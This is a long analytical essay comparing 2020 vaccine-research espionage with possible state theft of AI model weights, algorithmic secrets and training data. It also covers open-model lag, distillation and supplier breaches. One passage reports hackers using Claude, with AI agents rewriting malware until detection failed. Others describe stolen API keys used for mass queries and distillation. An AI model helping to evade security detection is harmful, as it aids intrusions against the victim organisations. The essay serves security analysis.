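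An ordinary account has drawbacks for a spy because the company that runs the model can see what the user asks, refuse some requests and close the account. A spy can avoid all of this by using an open-weight model, but must have the computers to run it.

Running a model for a few users takes far less computing power than training it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, a large model published in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to run it. A newer model may well need more, and serving a whole country would take many servers. But a state that could never train a leading model might still be able to run one for a small team of hackers or weapons engineers.

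A state short of chips doesn't necessarily have the strongest motive to steal model weights, because published weights also spare it the training it lacks the chips to do, legally and without years of effort. Theft adds only the gap in ability between the best secret model and the best published one. How long that gap stays useful depends on how fast models improve, but its size alone matters for motive. Closing it might help a government that wants to find unknown security flaws faster than its rivals a lot, while a hacker who wants convincing emails in good English would gain nothing.

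Algorithmic secrets, by contrast, mainly help states that can train large models, because a better training method is of little use without chips to train on. A state with less computing power can therefore use fewer of an AI developer's secrets.

### Russia

Russia's ambitions in AI are large and predate the pandemic, which is some evidence that its interest is lasting. Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, and in October 2019 he approved a national AI strategy that runs to 2030.

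Russia's computing power is modest by comparison. Western export controls have restricted its supply of advanced chips since 2022, and it has to buy many of them through other countries. But the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the technology company Yandex both train their own language models, so Russia could very probably run a stolen model. It might also make some use of algorithmic secrets.

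Its hackers also use American AI as customers. The developer Anthropic reported in September 2026 that someone using the name "JackPoterz" had used its Claude models to spy on more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. When security software detected the intruder's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Hackers still direct the work, and TrendAI's researchers saw no sign that such campaigns run entirely without people.

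Anthropic said the behaviour matched that of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. If the match is right, the group that tried to break into vaccine developers in 2020 got what it wanted from an AI developer by signing up. This attribution is weaker than the one from 2020, which three governments supported.

The same intruder did steal technology, though from other companies. He copied whole mailboxes from makers of drone parts and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how it was built. A chatbot subscription would not have given him this material. The choice of victims suggests that Russia steals technology its army can use soon, much as it wanted vaccine data that could help its own vaccine. An AI developer would become a higher priority if its models became clearly better at military work than anything Russia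 could rent or download.

### Iran

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in November 2021 that Iran should become one of the top ten countries in AI. US sanctions forbid American chipmakers to sell to Iran, and its government doesn't publish how many advanced chips it has obtained by other routes. Iran could probably gather enough to run a large model on a small scale, but it seems far from able to train one that competes with the leading models.

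Iranian hackers have used AI for fairly ordinary tasks. TrendAI's study describes one group that used Google's Gemini to find email addresses, research people and invent plausible reasons for writing to them. Another, CyberAv3ngers, which US authorities link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, its factory-set passwords and the electricity grid in Jordan. An Iranian propaganda operation used AI to write posts for accounts that posed as residents of Britain, the United States, Ireland and Venezuela.

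Published models can do most of this, so Iran has almost no reason to steal a secret one for these purposes. That could change if its hackers turned to harder tasks. Public reports may also describe only the clumsier groups that companies catch.

The Mabna campaign gives a better reason to expect Iranian theft. If Iran wanted foreign research enough to copy it from hundreds of universities over five years, it may also want unpublished AI research. But it would then have at least as much reason to target universities, where researchers work on methods that need fewer chips, as to target frontier AI developers.

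### North Korea

North Korea's motives are the hardest of the three to infer. In March 2025, its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had called for unmanned systems and AI to get top priority after watching tests of AI-equipped drones. Sanctions cut the country off from the legal chip trade, and it probably has less computing power than Russia or Iran, so it would have little direct use for algorithmic secrets for training the largest models.

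North Korea also has a financial reason to get workers into AI companies. They apply for remote jobs abroad under false names and earn wages for the government. TrendAI's researchers saw them use software to change their faces on camera, AI to write their CVs and chatbots to answer technical questions during live interviews. According to the US Department of Justice, workers in one such scheme got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In at least one case, they gained unauthorised access to sensitive technical information at a defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment.

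The researchers also say that North Korean applicants have increasingly targeted AI companies. The applicants may be drawn by the high pay, so this doesn't show that the government wants AI models. But a worker who takes the job for the salary can still copy code once he has a company laptop, and the government could use it or try to sell it. The vaccine analogy is a poor guide to motive here, because the North Korean recruiters who offered fake jobs to vaccine researchers in 2020 wanted to get into a particular company, whereas these applicants would welcome a job almost anywhere.

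### China

China needs AI secrets more than Russia, Iran or North Korea do, and is better able to use them. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Michigan Public also lists AI and medical technology among the aims of "Made in China 2025", an earlier industrial plan. Chinese spies who stole both kinds of technology would have been serving the same priorities even without a pandemic.

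TrendAI rates China's domestic AI industry as the strongest of the four. US export controls limit the chips its companies can buy, but they train large models and can quickly adopt a better method. They can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, of distilling its models in 2026. It said Alibaba's operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak.

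Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. If their distillation of American models works, some of what American developers keep secret ends up in models that Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers can download for free. Each successful copy reduces what those hackers would gain by breaking into the developers' systems.

In one case TrendAI describes, an intruder was using an American AI service to help steal passwords inside a network, and switched to a Chinese service when the American one stopped working reliably. The researchers could not say with confidence who the intruder was.

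### A longer threat, or a weaker one?

The vaccine case may make the threat to AI developers look shorter than it is. A government could stop pursuing a vaccine once it had enough doses, but national plans for AI run to 2030, and reaching one goal is likely to produce another. In this respect AI looks more like the space race. The New York Times report contrasted that race, in which American and Soviet spies worked for decades, with the vaccine race, in which the pandemic compressed the same kind of contest into months.

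This argument's weak point is its reliance on declared aims. A speech about becoming a leader in AI is much weaker evidence of what spies have orders to steal than the alleged instructions to Xu. Governments declare many aims, and a government could pursue this one by buying chips and training engineers.

The vaccine case may instead overstate the threat, since Russia, Iran and North Korea can get much of what they want from AI without stealing a model. The 2026 reports support this view well for everyday hacking and propaganda. They provide less evidence about weapons research or code-breaking, where a government would avoid typing its questions into an American company's website. Companies such as Anthropic can also report only on people who use their services, so a group that has stolen a model, or runs an open-weight one on its own computers, would not appear in their records.

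The two conclusions are compatible because a state may try less hard but for much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state made 20 serious attempts a year on vaccine research for a year and a half, or 30 in total. If it made only 4 a year on AI developers but continued for ten years, the total would be 40. A security team that had prepared for a short crisis would be poorly prepared for ten years of attempts.

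The vaccine case probably overstates Iran's motive the most, since Iranian hackers seem to be getting by with public models and Iran could use few of the secrets. It overstates Russia's motive less, because Russia has more chips and a record of stealing military technology that it can't rent. For North Korea, the answer depends on what counts as an attempt. The earlier example used a guess of 30% for the chance that a state which steals only under pressure would try to break into an AI developer. For North Korea, that is far too low if job applications count, and may be too high if only attempts to copy model weights count. The vaccine case understates how long the threat from all three countries will last. It understates this even more for China, which has the longest record of stealing technology and the most use for it.

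These judgements depend on Russia, Iran and North Korea continuing to have access to good AI that others control. American developers could restrict their strongest models to a few approved customers. Chinese companies could stop publishing model weights, or fall too far behind for their models to be a substitute. Russia, Iran and North Korea would then each want a product that none of them could easily make or buy, a situation closer to the vaccine shortage of 2020.

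## How long is a stolen secret worth having?

A government gains little from a stolen secret once it could have had the same thing without stealing it. The time from the theft until then is the secret's shelf life. It ends when the owner publishes the secret, when something better replaces it, or when the thief has no more use for it. The hacking of 2020 would be a poor guide to AI if vaccine data went stale within months and AI secrets will stay valuable for years. Most of the dates for vaccines are in public records. For AI, the best evidence comes from measurements of how quickly free models catch up with secret ones.

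### How vaccine secrets came out

In 2020, governments probably most wanted to know whether any vaccine worked, and companies published that first. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started their large trial on 27 July 2020 and announced on 9 November that the vaccine seemed more than 90% effective. On 8 December, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posted a briefing document for its outside advisers, with detailed figures on efficacy and side effects. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results two days later. There were 8 cases of COVID-19 among people who received the vaccine and 162 among those who received a placebo. Moderna, the American maker of a similar vaccine, published its trial results in the same journal on 30 December.

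Regulators' published documents probably reduced the value of other thefts too. The EMA disclosed its breach on 9 December, one day after the FDA's document appeared. The intruders may have read some of the same figures only a few weeks before the FDA published them, though they also took internal emails that the EMA would never have published.

The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both contain mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make one of the virus's proteins. The core of each vaccine's recipe is its mRNA sequence, the order of the chemical units in the molecule. In March 2021, researchers at Stanford University worked out both sequences from the drops left in used vials and posted them publicly on GitHub. Any well-equipped laboratory with a nearly empty vial could have done the same, so a stolen sequence was worth little once clinics had doses.

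A patent office can keep an application secret for up to 18 months, which the patent lawyer Mary Munroe told Winterford leaves competitors with a "blind spot". Companies keep improving a drug during that time, so the application may describe an older version by the time anyone else reads it.

Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, showed how far published information could take a competent laboratory. It was part of a World Health Organization programme to spread mRNA manufacturing to poorer countries. In February 2022 it announced that it had made small quantities of a copy of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help, using the sequence from Stanford. But it still had to learn to make the vaccine in bulk to a consistent standard, and then test it in people.

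### What the companies kept secret

Afrigen lacked process know-how, much of which drug companies deliberately leave out of their patents. In an example from Winterford, a manufacturer might get 10% more from its process by buying a raw material from a particular supplier, and the patent is unlikely to mention it. Munroe called this kind of trade secret "an amazing target for cyber attacks", because a company that hasn't patented something has only secrecy to protect it.

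Process know-how has no publication date and ages slowly. The FDA approves the whole manufacturing process along with the drug, so a manufacturer that wants to change a filter may have to go through certification again. A stolen description could therefore still match the factory's process years later.

Drug companies may exaggerate how much a copier needs to steal. In February 2020 the Chinese company BrightGene announced that it had copied Gilead's remdesivir and was ready to mass-produce it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, another Chinese company, Beijing Mabworks, copied an experimental treatment and claimed to have found everything it needed in patent documents. When Winterford asked a pharmaceutical executive whether anyone could precisely reproduce such drugs from a patent alone, the executive replied, "That's a lie." Neither side is neutral, so the Afrigen case is better evidence.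 In that case, public information was enough to make a laboratory sample but not to set up factory production.

The table shows how long each kind of vaccine secret would have lasted after a theft on 1 July 2020.

| What the thief took | When outsiders could get it | Time as a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech trial data | 8 December 2020, from the FDA | About 5 months |
| Moderna's mRNA sequence | March 2021, from the Stanford researchers | About 9 months |
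| A patent application filed that day | By January 2022, from the patent office | Up to 18 months |
| Process know-how | Never in full | Still running when Afrigen made its copy, 19 months later |

The first row overstates the thief's advantage, because the large trial had not begun on 1 July. On that day a hacker could have taken only its design and the data from smaller, earlier trials, and would have had to stay in the network to collect the rest. The FDA published the decisive figures in detail about a month after they became available, and the companies announced the main result almost immediately.

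### What an AI developer has to lose

An AI developer's secrets also differ in how they age. Stolen model weights work as well as the original from the first day, nobody can recall them, and they keep working after the developer releases something better. The thief gradually loses the advantage over people who stole nothing, because open-weight models improve until one is as good.

Algorithmic secrets leak in more ways. Researchers gossip, change employers, or work out a rival's method from what it has published. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasons through a problem before answering,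 several other developers released similar models within months. Merely knowing that something is possible can persuade rivals to work on it.

These examples are a biased sample, since outsiders hear about the methods that rivals copied but not those that stayed secret. A method can also outlast the model it came from, because developers can reuse it in the next one. But a thief has to train a model to benefit from the method, and Epoch AI suggests three months as a typical length for a training run. If rivals work out the same method in seven months, a thief who needs three months to train a model has an advantage for about four.

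Developers guard their training data even when they give away their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. Training data is therefore the closest thing in AI to process know-how, because the owner keeps it back even when the product is public, and it probably loses value slowly, though there seems to be no public measurement of how slowly. However, a rival can collect a partial substitute by distillation. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and about 4 billion can be enough to distil a strong reasoning model.

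Plans mostly lose their value on a date the developer chooses, as a release schedule does at launch. A record of which experiments failed would stay useful longer and could save a rival a lot of money, since AI developers spend more of their computing power on experiments than on the final training of the models they sell.

### How quickly free models catch up

Weights are the only secrets with anything like a measured shelf life, which comes from studies of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. Its researchers combined results from many tests into one score per model. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

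"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. The gap grew to six months when they required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher. A thief loses a real advantage only when the free model is about as good, so six months may be the fairer figure here.

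Another method measures the lag of each open model separately. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of an open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months' advantage over anyone who waited to download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was longer for other open models, at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

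Mozilla compared open and closed models using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla found that open models trailed by about 4.4 months, while the length of task that closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about 7 hours, so stealing the closed model adds only tasks between 7 and 12 hours long.

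A state hacking group would care most about hacking ability, and there the gap is wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks that test one skill than on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

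### What the measured lags leave out

All these studies compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka adds that developers may have reached a given score earlier in private. These unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing. A model copied during internal testing keeps its lead in the months before release as well as after, and competitors have less to distil if the developer never releases it.

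Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its measured lag could not predict when open models would match them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If ordinary closed models took seven months to reach its level and open models followed six or seven months later, its lead over open models would last 13 or 14 months. This estimate is rough because it adds a lead over a trend to a gap between actual models, but it shows that an average lag of four months could greatly understate an exceptional model's lead.

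Public tests may favour open models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One plausible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that developers of open models tune them harder for well-known tests. Part of the difference could also be an artefact, since private testers often run open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

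How far Chinese models appear to lag depends on the test, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead could shrink. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the model's offensive hacking together and found it far behind the American leaders. CAISI had reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2. Amodei had a commercial interest in his estimate, but on hacking it has held up better than the general test scores would suggest.

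Still, a free model can be good enough without being the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 also turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. For a hacker who wants only such attacks, a stolen model would not be worth having even on the day it was taken.

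Forecasts disagree on whether the gap will shrink or grow. Mozilla estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but such short trends are a poor basis for predicting 2027. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag of Chinese models could instead grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American developers get better at blocking distillation. That figure is also an estimate, but the causes are real constraints on the companies that publish most of the leading open models.

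A more basic difficulty is that a lag describes the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 separates two lengths of time that people tend to confuse: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The studies measure the first. A thief deciding whether to steal today's best model needs to know the second, and the two match only if progress continues at a similar pace.

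### One window or nine

Trial data stolen on 1 July 2020 stayed secret until 8 December, a little over five months. A model stolen on its release day keeps its lead over free models for about four months, if Epoch AI's average applies. Both figures are uncertain, so neither secret clearly lasts longer than the other.

Both figures depend on when the theft happens. A hacker who gets the weights two months after release has two months of advantage left. One who got Pfizer's results in mid-November 2020 had about three weeks before the FDA published them.

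What happens afterwards is different. Once Pfizer's results were public, nobody had a reason to steal them again. By the time a free model catches up with a stolen one, the developer has usually trained a better one, and the reason to steal returns. Three years is 36 months, so a shelf life of four months gives:

36 / 4 = 9 windows

The vaccine's trial results offered one window. The figure of nine windows is only an illustration, because models don't come out on a fixed schedule. Epoch AI's stricter lag of six months would give six windows, and a lag of nine months would give four. With a longer lag, each theft is worth more, but the thief has fewer chances to repeat it.

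Treating vaccines as having a single window is also a simplification. Several companies ran trials, and the makers of the mRNA vaccines released versions adapted to the Omicron variant in autumn 2022. But those versions used largely the same manufacturing process with a changed sequence, and by then most governments that wanted doses could buy them.

Repeated attempts can give a state a substantial chance of success even if each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a state has a 5% chance of stealing the weights in any one window. Its chance of succeeding at least once in nine windows is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. This treats the windows as independent, which they wouldn't be, because a developer that catches an intruder will improve its defences and a hacker who fails may still learn how the network works.

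The nine windows also don't each require a separate break-in. A group that stayed hidden in a developer's network for a year could copy three successive models without repeating the riskiest part of the work. States that want to keep up should therefore value lasting access more than a quick theft. An analyst who expected attempts to follow the pattern set by the vaccine trial results of 2020 would predict a burst before a launch and far fewer afterwards, and so would underestimate the threat to AI developers.

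### Is a lead in AI a lasting asset?

One objection to the comparison is that AI capability is a lasting strategic asset, whereas vaccine data was perishable. There is good evidence for the claim about AI. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of at least four months and as many as 14. Rivals have matched one American model after another, but the United States has kept its lead.

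That lead depends largely on data centres and staff, which nobody can copy over a network. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI doubts that copied methods and distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A thief who takes a model's weights gets that model without the resources to develop the next one.

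The objection therefore compares an industry in one case with a stolen file in the other. Moderna and BioNTech also had a lasting asset in 2020, the ability to design and manufacture mRNA vaccines, and they kept it after publishing their trial results. Stolen trial data and stolen model weights stay valuable for similar lengths of time, and in both cases a single break-in transfers little of the lasting asset.

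The objection is right that a short lead can have permanent effects. A government could use a stolen model for four months to find unknown flaws in its rivals' networks, then keep what it learned and any access it had gained after free models caught up. The advantage might also start to compound. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the best models will noticeably speed up their owners' research, which could widen the gap between leaders and followers. Stolen weights would then stay ahead of free models for longer, and a thief with enough chips could use the weights to improve its own models.

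China comes closest to being able to do that, so a single theft of methods or experimental records might be worth more to it than several thefts of weights. Iran and North Korea would mostly get a model that becomes outdated, and they would have to steal again to stay ahead of what they could download.

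## Does it matter that advanced AI is held by a few firms?

A hacker seeking COVID-19 vaccine research in 2020 had about 200 projects to target, while one seeking the weights of a leading AI model in late 2026 has about five companies. If states put the same total effort into both, each AI developer would face far more of it than a typical vaccine laboratory did, and predictions based on the vaccine record would understate the danger to each developer. But some vaccine projects attracted hackers more than others, and both drug companies and AI developers share some of their secrets with outsiders.

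### Counting the vaccine projects

The World Health Organization's (WHO) public list, *DRAFT landscape of COVID-19 candidate vaccines* (2020), had 198 candidates on 19 October 2020, with 44 in human trials and 154 in preclinical development, meaning laboratory and animal work. On 4 April, WHO had listed 62, with 2 in human trials. According to WHO's *COVID-19 vaccine tracker and landscape*, staff drew on trial registries, research databases and a network of researchers and companies, so they could have missed a project that its developers kept quiet. GIDEON, a database of infectious diseases, listed 212 candidates on 19 October.

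The projects were spread around the world. Institutes in Kazakhstan and Cuba had candidates in human trials, and laboratories in Bangladesh, Egypt, Slovenia and Thailand were at earlier stages. But some developers had more than one of the 198 candidates, and some partners worked with several developers. At least six of the candidates on the October list used, or might use, an ingredient from the American company Dynavax that strengthens the immune response.

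Only ten candidates had reached phase 3, the large final trials. Four were Chinese (one from Sinovac, one from CanSino and two from Sinopharm) and one came from Russia's Gamaleya institute. The other five came from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Moderna, and BioNTech and Pfizer. A Chinese or Russian spy who wanted a leading Western vaccine therefore had about five developers to target.

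### Counting the AI developers

Nobody keeps an official list of frontier AI developers, and the number depends on the measure. If the list included every company whose model was at most six months behind the best one on general tests, China's Moonshot would be on it, since its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

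A more useful rule for predicting theft of weights adds a second condition, that the company keeps the weights of its best models secret. In late 2026 that leaves about five companies, all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The first three are hard to dispute, but a stricter limit might exclude Meta, xAI or both. A thief interested only in hacking ability might target only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models made the exceptional gains of April 2026.

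The list of possible targets is longer for algorithmic secrets. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights but not everything about how they trained their models, so a rival government could still have a reason to break in.

### How many campaigns per target?

Suppose states run ten serious hacking campaigns, a number invented for illustration. If they divide the campaigns evenly among 200 vaccine projects, there is one campaign for every twenty projects. If there are only five targets, as with AI developers, each faces two campaigns, which is 40 times as many per target.

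That comparison exaggerates the difference because it assumes that hackers were as likely to target a university running early animal tests as Moderna. The table shows how the result changes if they chose their targets more carefully.

| Where the ten campaigns go | Targets | Campaigns per target |
|---|---|---|
| All vaccine projects | 200 | 0.05 |
| Vaccine candidates in human trials | 44 | 0.23 |
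| Vaccine candidates in phase 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Western vaccine candidates in phase 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Frontier AI developers | 5 | 2 |

The evidence from 2020 suggests the hackers favoured the leaders, though not exclusively. The Wall Street Journal's report of hacking attempts named Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca, three of the five Western leaders. However, some of the seven companies in Microsoft's November report were in Canada, France, India and South Korea, and no developer from those countries had a phase 3 candidate on WHO's October list. So the hackers were probably also attacking some second-rank developers, or partners of the leading ones.

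The realistic number of vaccine targets was therefore probably between 5 and 44. An AI developer would face one to nine times as many campaigns as a vaccine maker worth hacking, rather than 40 times as many. The vaccine case still somewhat understates the pressure on each AI developer, but most of the apparent difference comes from counting vaccine projects that interested few spies.

The pressure on one company also differs from the chance that a state gets what it wants. If each campaign has a 10% chance of success, a developer that faces two of them has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of losing its secrets. The chance that at least one of the ten campaigns succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, however many targets share them. Concentration therefore matters a great deal to a company's security team, but it doesn't change the odds for a state that would accept any leading model. This assumes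 a fixed number of campaigns and equally well-defended targets.

### Five companies are easier to protect together

The second assumption may be wrong, because having only a few firms could make AI developers easier to protect. A government can warn five companies in one meeting, and if one of them finds an intruder, the other four can look for the same signs that day. Nobody could have done this for 198 vaccine projects in dozens of countries, when some of those countries were hacking each other.

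When attacks are spread across many organisations, the victims also compete for help. In October 2026, which security specialists call "Black October", hackers using AI tools broke into so many companies that some victims could not find anyone to investigate. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli security company Sygnia, said his firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. This account comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported large increases in breaches (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times). Five rich companies can pay investigators to be available at all times, but a small biotech firm or university laboratory usually cannot.

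If joint protection cut each campaign's chance of success from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would fall from 65% to 40%. Having few holders would then make a theft less likely overall, even though each holder faced more attacks. But somebody has to organise the protection, and competitors may not want to tell each other about their weaknesses.

A successful theft from one of the five firms would also do more damage than the theft of a vaccine candidate. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so a spy might have copied one that later failed its trials, whereas a leading AI model already works when it is stolen. Because there are so few leading models, one theft could give a state something close to the best AI in the world.

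### Suppliers hold secrets too

Other companies also hold weights, data and access keys. An AI developer that sells its model through a cloud service normally has to put a copy of the weights in that service's data centres. It may buy training data from one supplier and use another to study its customers' behaviour. Its customers also give their access keys to companies that make programming tools.

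Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). On 6 October it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached passwords and API keys that customers had stored with Fireworks. API keys are codes that let one program use another company's service. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company at first had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

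In the other breach, on 24 October, an intruder got more customer data by reaching Fireworks' development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that tens of thousands of files were involved.

Fireworks blamed the earlier breach on a well-known criminal group that hacks for money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The company did not say who carried out the later breach, and it did not accuse a state of either one. No public information links the incomplete weights to a frontier AI developer.

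The damage spread to other companies. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of programming sessions. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used the exposed key to copy those records. Some of these records contained credentials for Cursor's online business tools. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in Cursor's online marketplace.

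The tampered program stayed there for about 11 hours and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computers of anyone who installed it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that as many as 5,000 programmers were exposed. No one has reported that the attacker broke into Anthropic. But if one of those programmers had worked at an AI developer, a state hacking group could have used the same method to get inside the company.

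Uber and the software company Notion also traced thefts of their data to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses.

### A market for stolen access

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed incidents in October, all of which host AI applications or make tools for AI programmers. By early November the security company Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, had raised the count to at least 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no single flaw behind the breaches and did not have enough evidence to blame them all on one group.

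The attackers mainly wanted keys to AI models. Within 30 minutes of one theft, a program tested a stolen key by requesting Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. Four days later the thieves used the key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from many developers. About 90% succeeded. Criminals can resell this kind of access and leave the key's owner with the bill, which Google's investigators have seen reach $1 million at some organisations, according to Greig.

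Stolen keys can also help with distillation, because whoever holds them can query a closed model under other customers' names. OpenCode, whose online console stores users' keys to several AI services, called its October breach a large-scale distillation attack. It then contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode did not say how the attackers got in. It may be wrong about their purpose, since users also reported unauthorised charges, which reselling stolen access would cause. If OpenCode is right, breaking into one small toolmaker helped somebody copy the abilities of several leading models without attacking their developers.

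### Mercor and the training data

Mercor hires large numbers of experts to produce training data for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, reported that hackers had stolen private data from Mercor and auctioned it. This included training data and internal information that could help someone impersonate Mercor's experts. Mercor also holds sensitive personal and biometric data, which it uses to check the experts' identities. A person familiar with the matter said Mercor had paid a ransom, but it was unclear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway.

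CAIS did not name a culprit. It reported Google's finding that hackers linked to North Korea carried out one of the largest attacks in the same wave, but did not say that this was the attack on Mercor. An auction and a ransom suggest ordinary criminals, but they are weak evidence against North Korea, whose hackers also steal for money.

The Mercor theft may matter more to AI developers than the lost passwords at Fireworks, because a company can replace a password in minutes, while good training data probably stays useful for a long time. The theft also exposed material from a supplier that two of the five leading developers shared. Once criminals put stolen data up for auction, a state can buy it.

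Some suppliers hold much less. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. OpenAI said the theft exposed limited information about some users, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. This information can help a hacker choose targets for fake login pages, but it doesn't include anything about how OpenAI's models work.

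### Vaccine makers had partners too

Vaccine secrets were just as widely spread. Drug companies relied on hospitals and contractors to run their trials, and criminals hacked one contractor, Hammersmith Medicines Research, in 2020. Moderna hired the Swiss company Lonza to make the active ingredient of its vaccine, so Lonza needed to know much of the manufacturing process.

Drug companies also had to share secrets with regulators, who will not approve a vaccine without trial data and details of its manufacture. This is why the intruders at the EMA could look for documents about several companies' vaccines in one place. AI developers do not have to give a regulator their weights before releasing a model in the United States or Europe, so there is one fewer kind of outside organization from which the weights could be stolen.

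For both vaccines and AI, counting only the main companies understates the number of possible targets. The vaccine episode is a good guide here because it would lead an analyst to expect attacks on outside organisations that hold other companies' secrets. Such attacks did happen at Mercor and Fireworks, although the only culprits identified are criminals.

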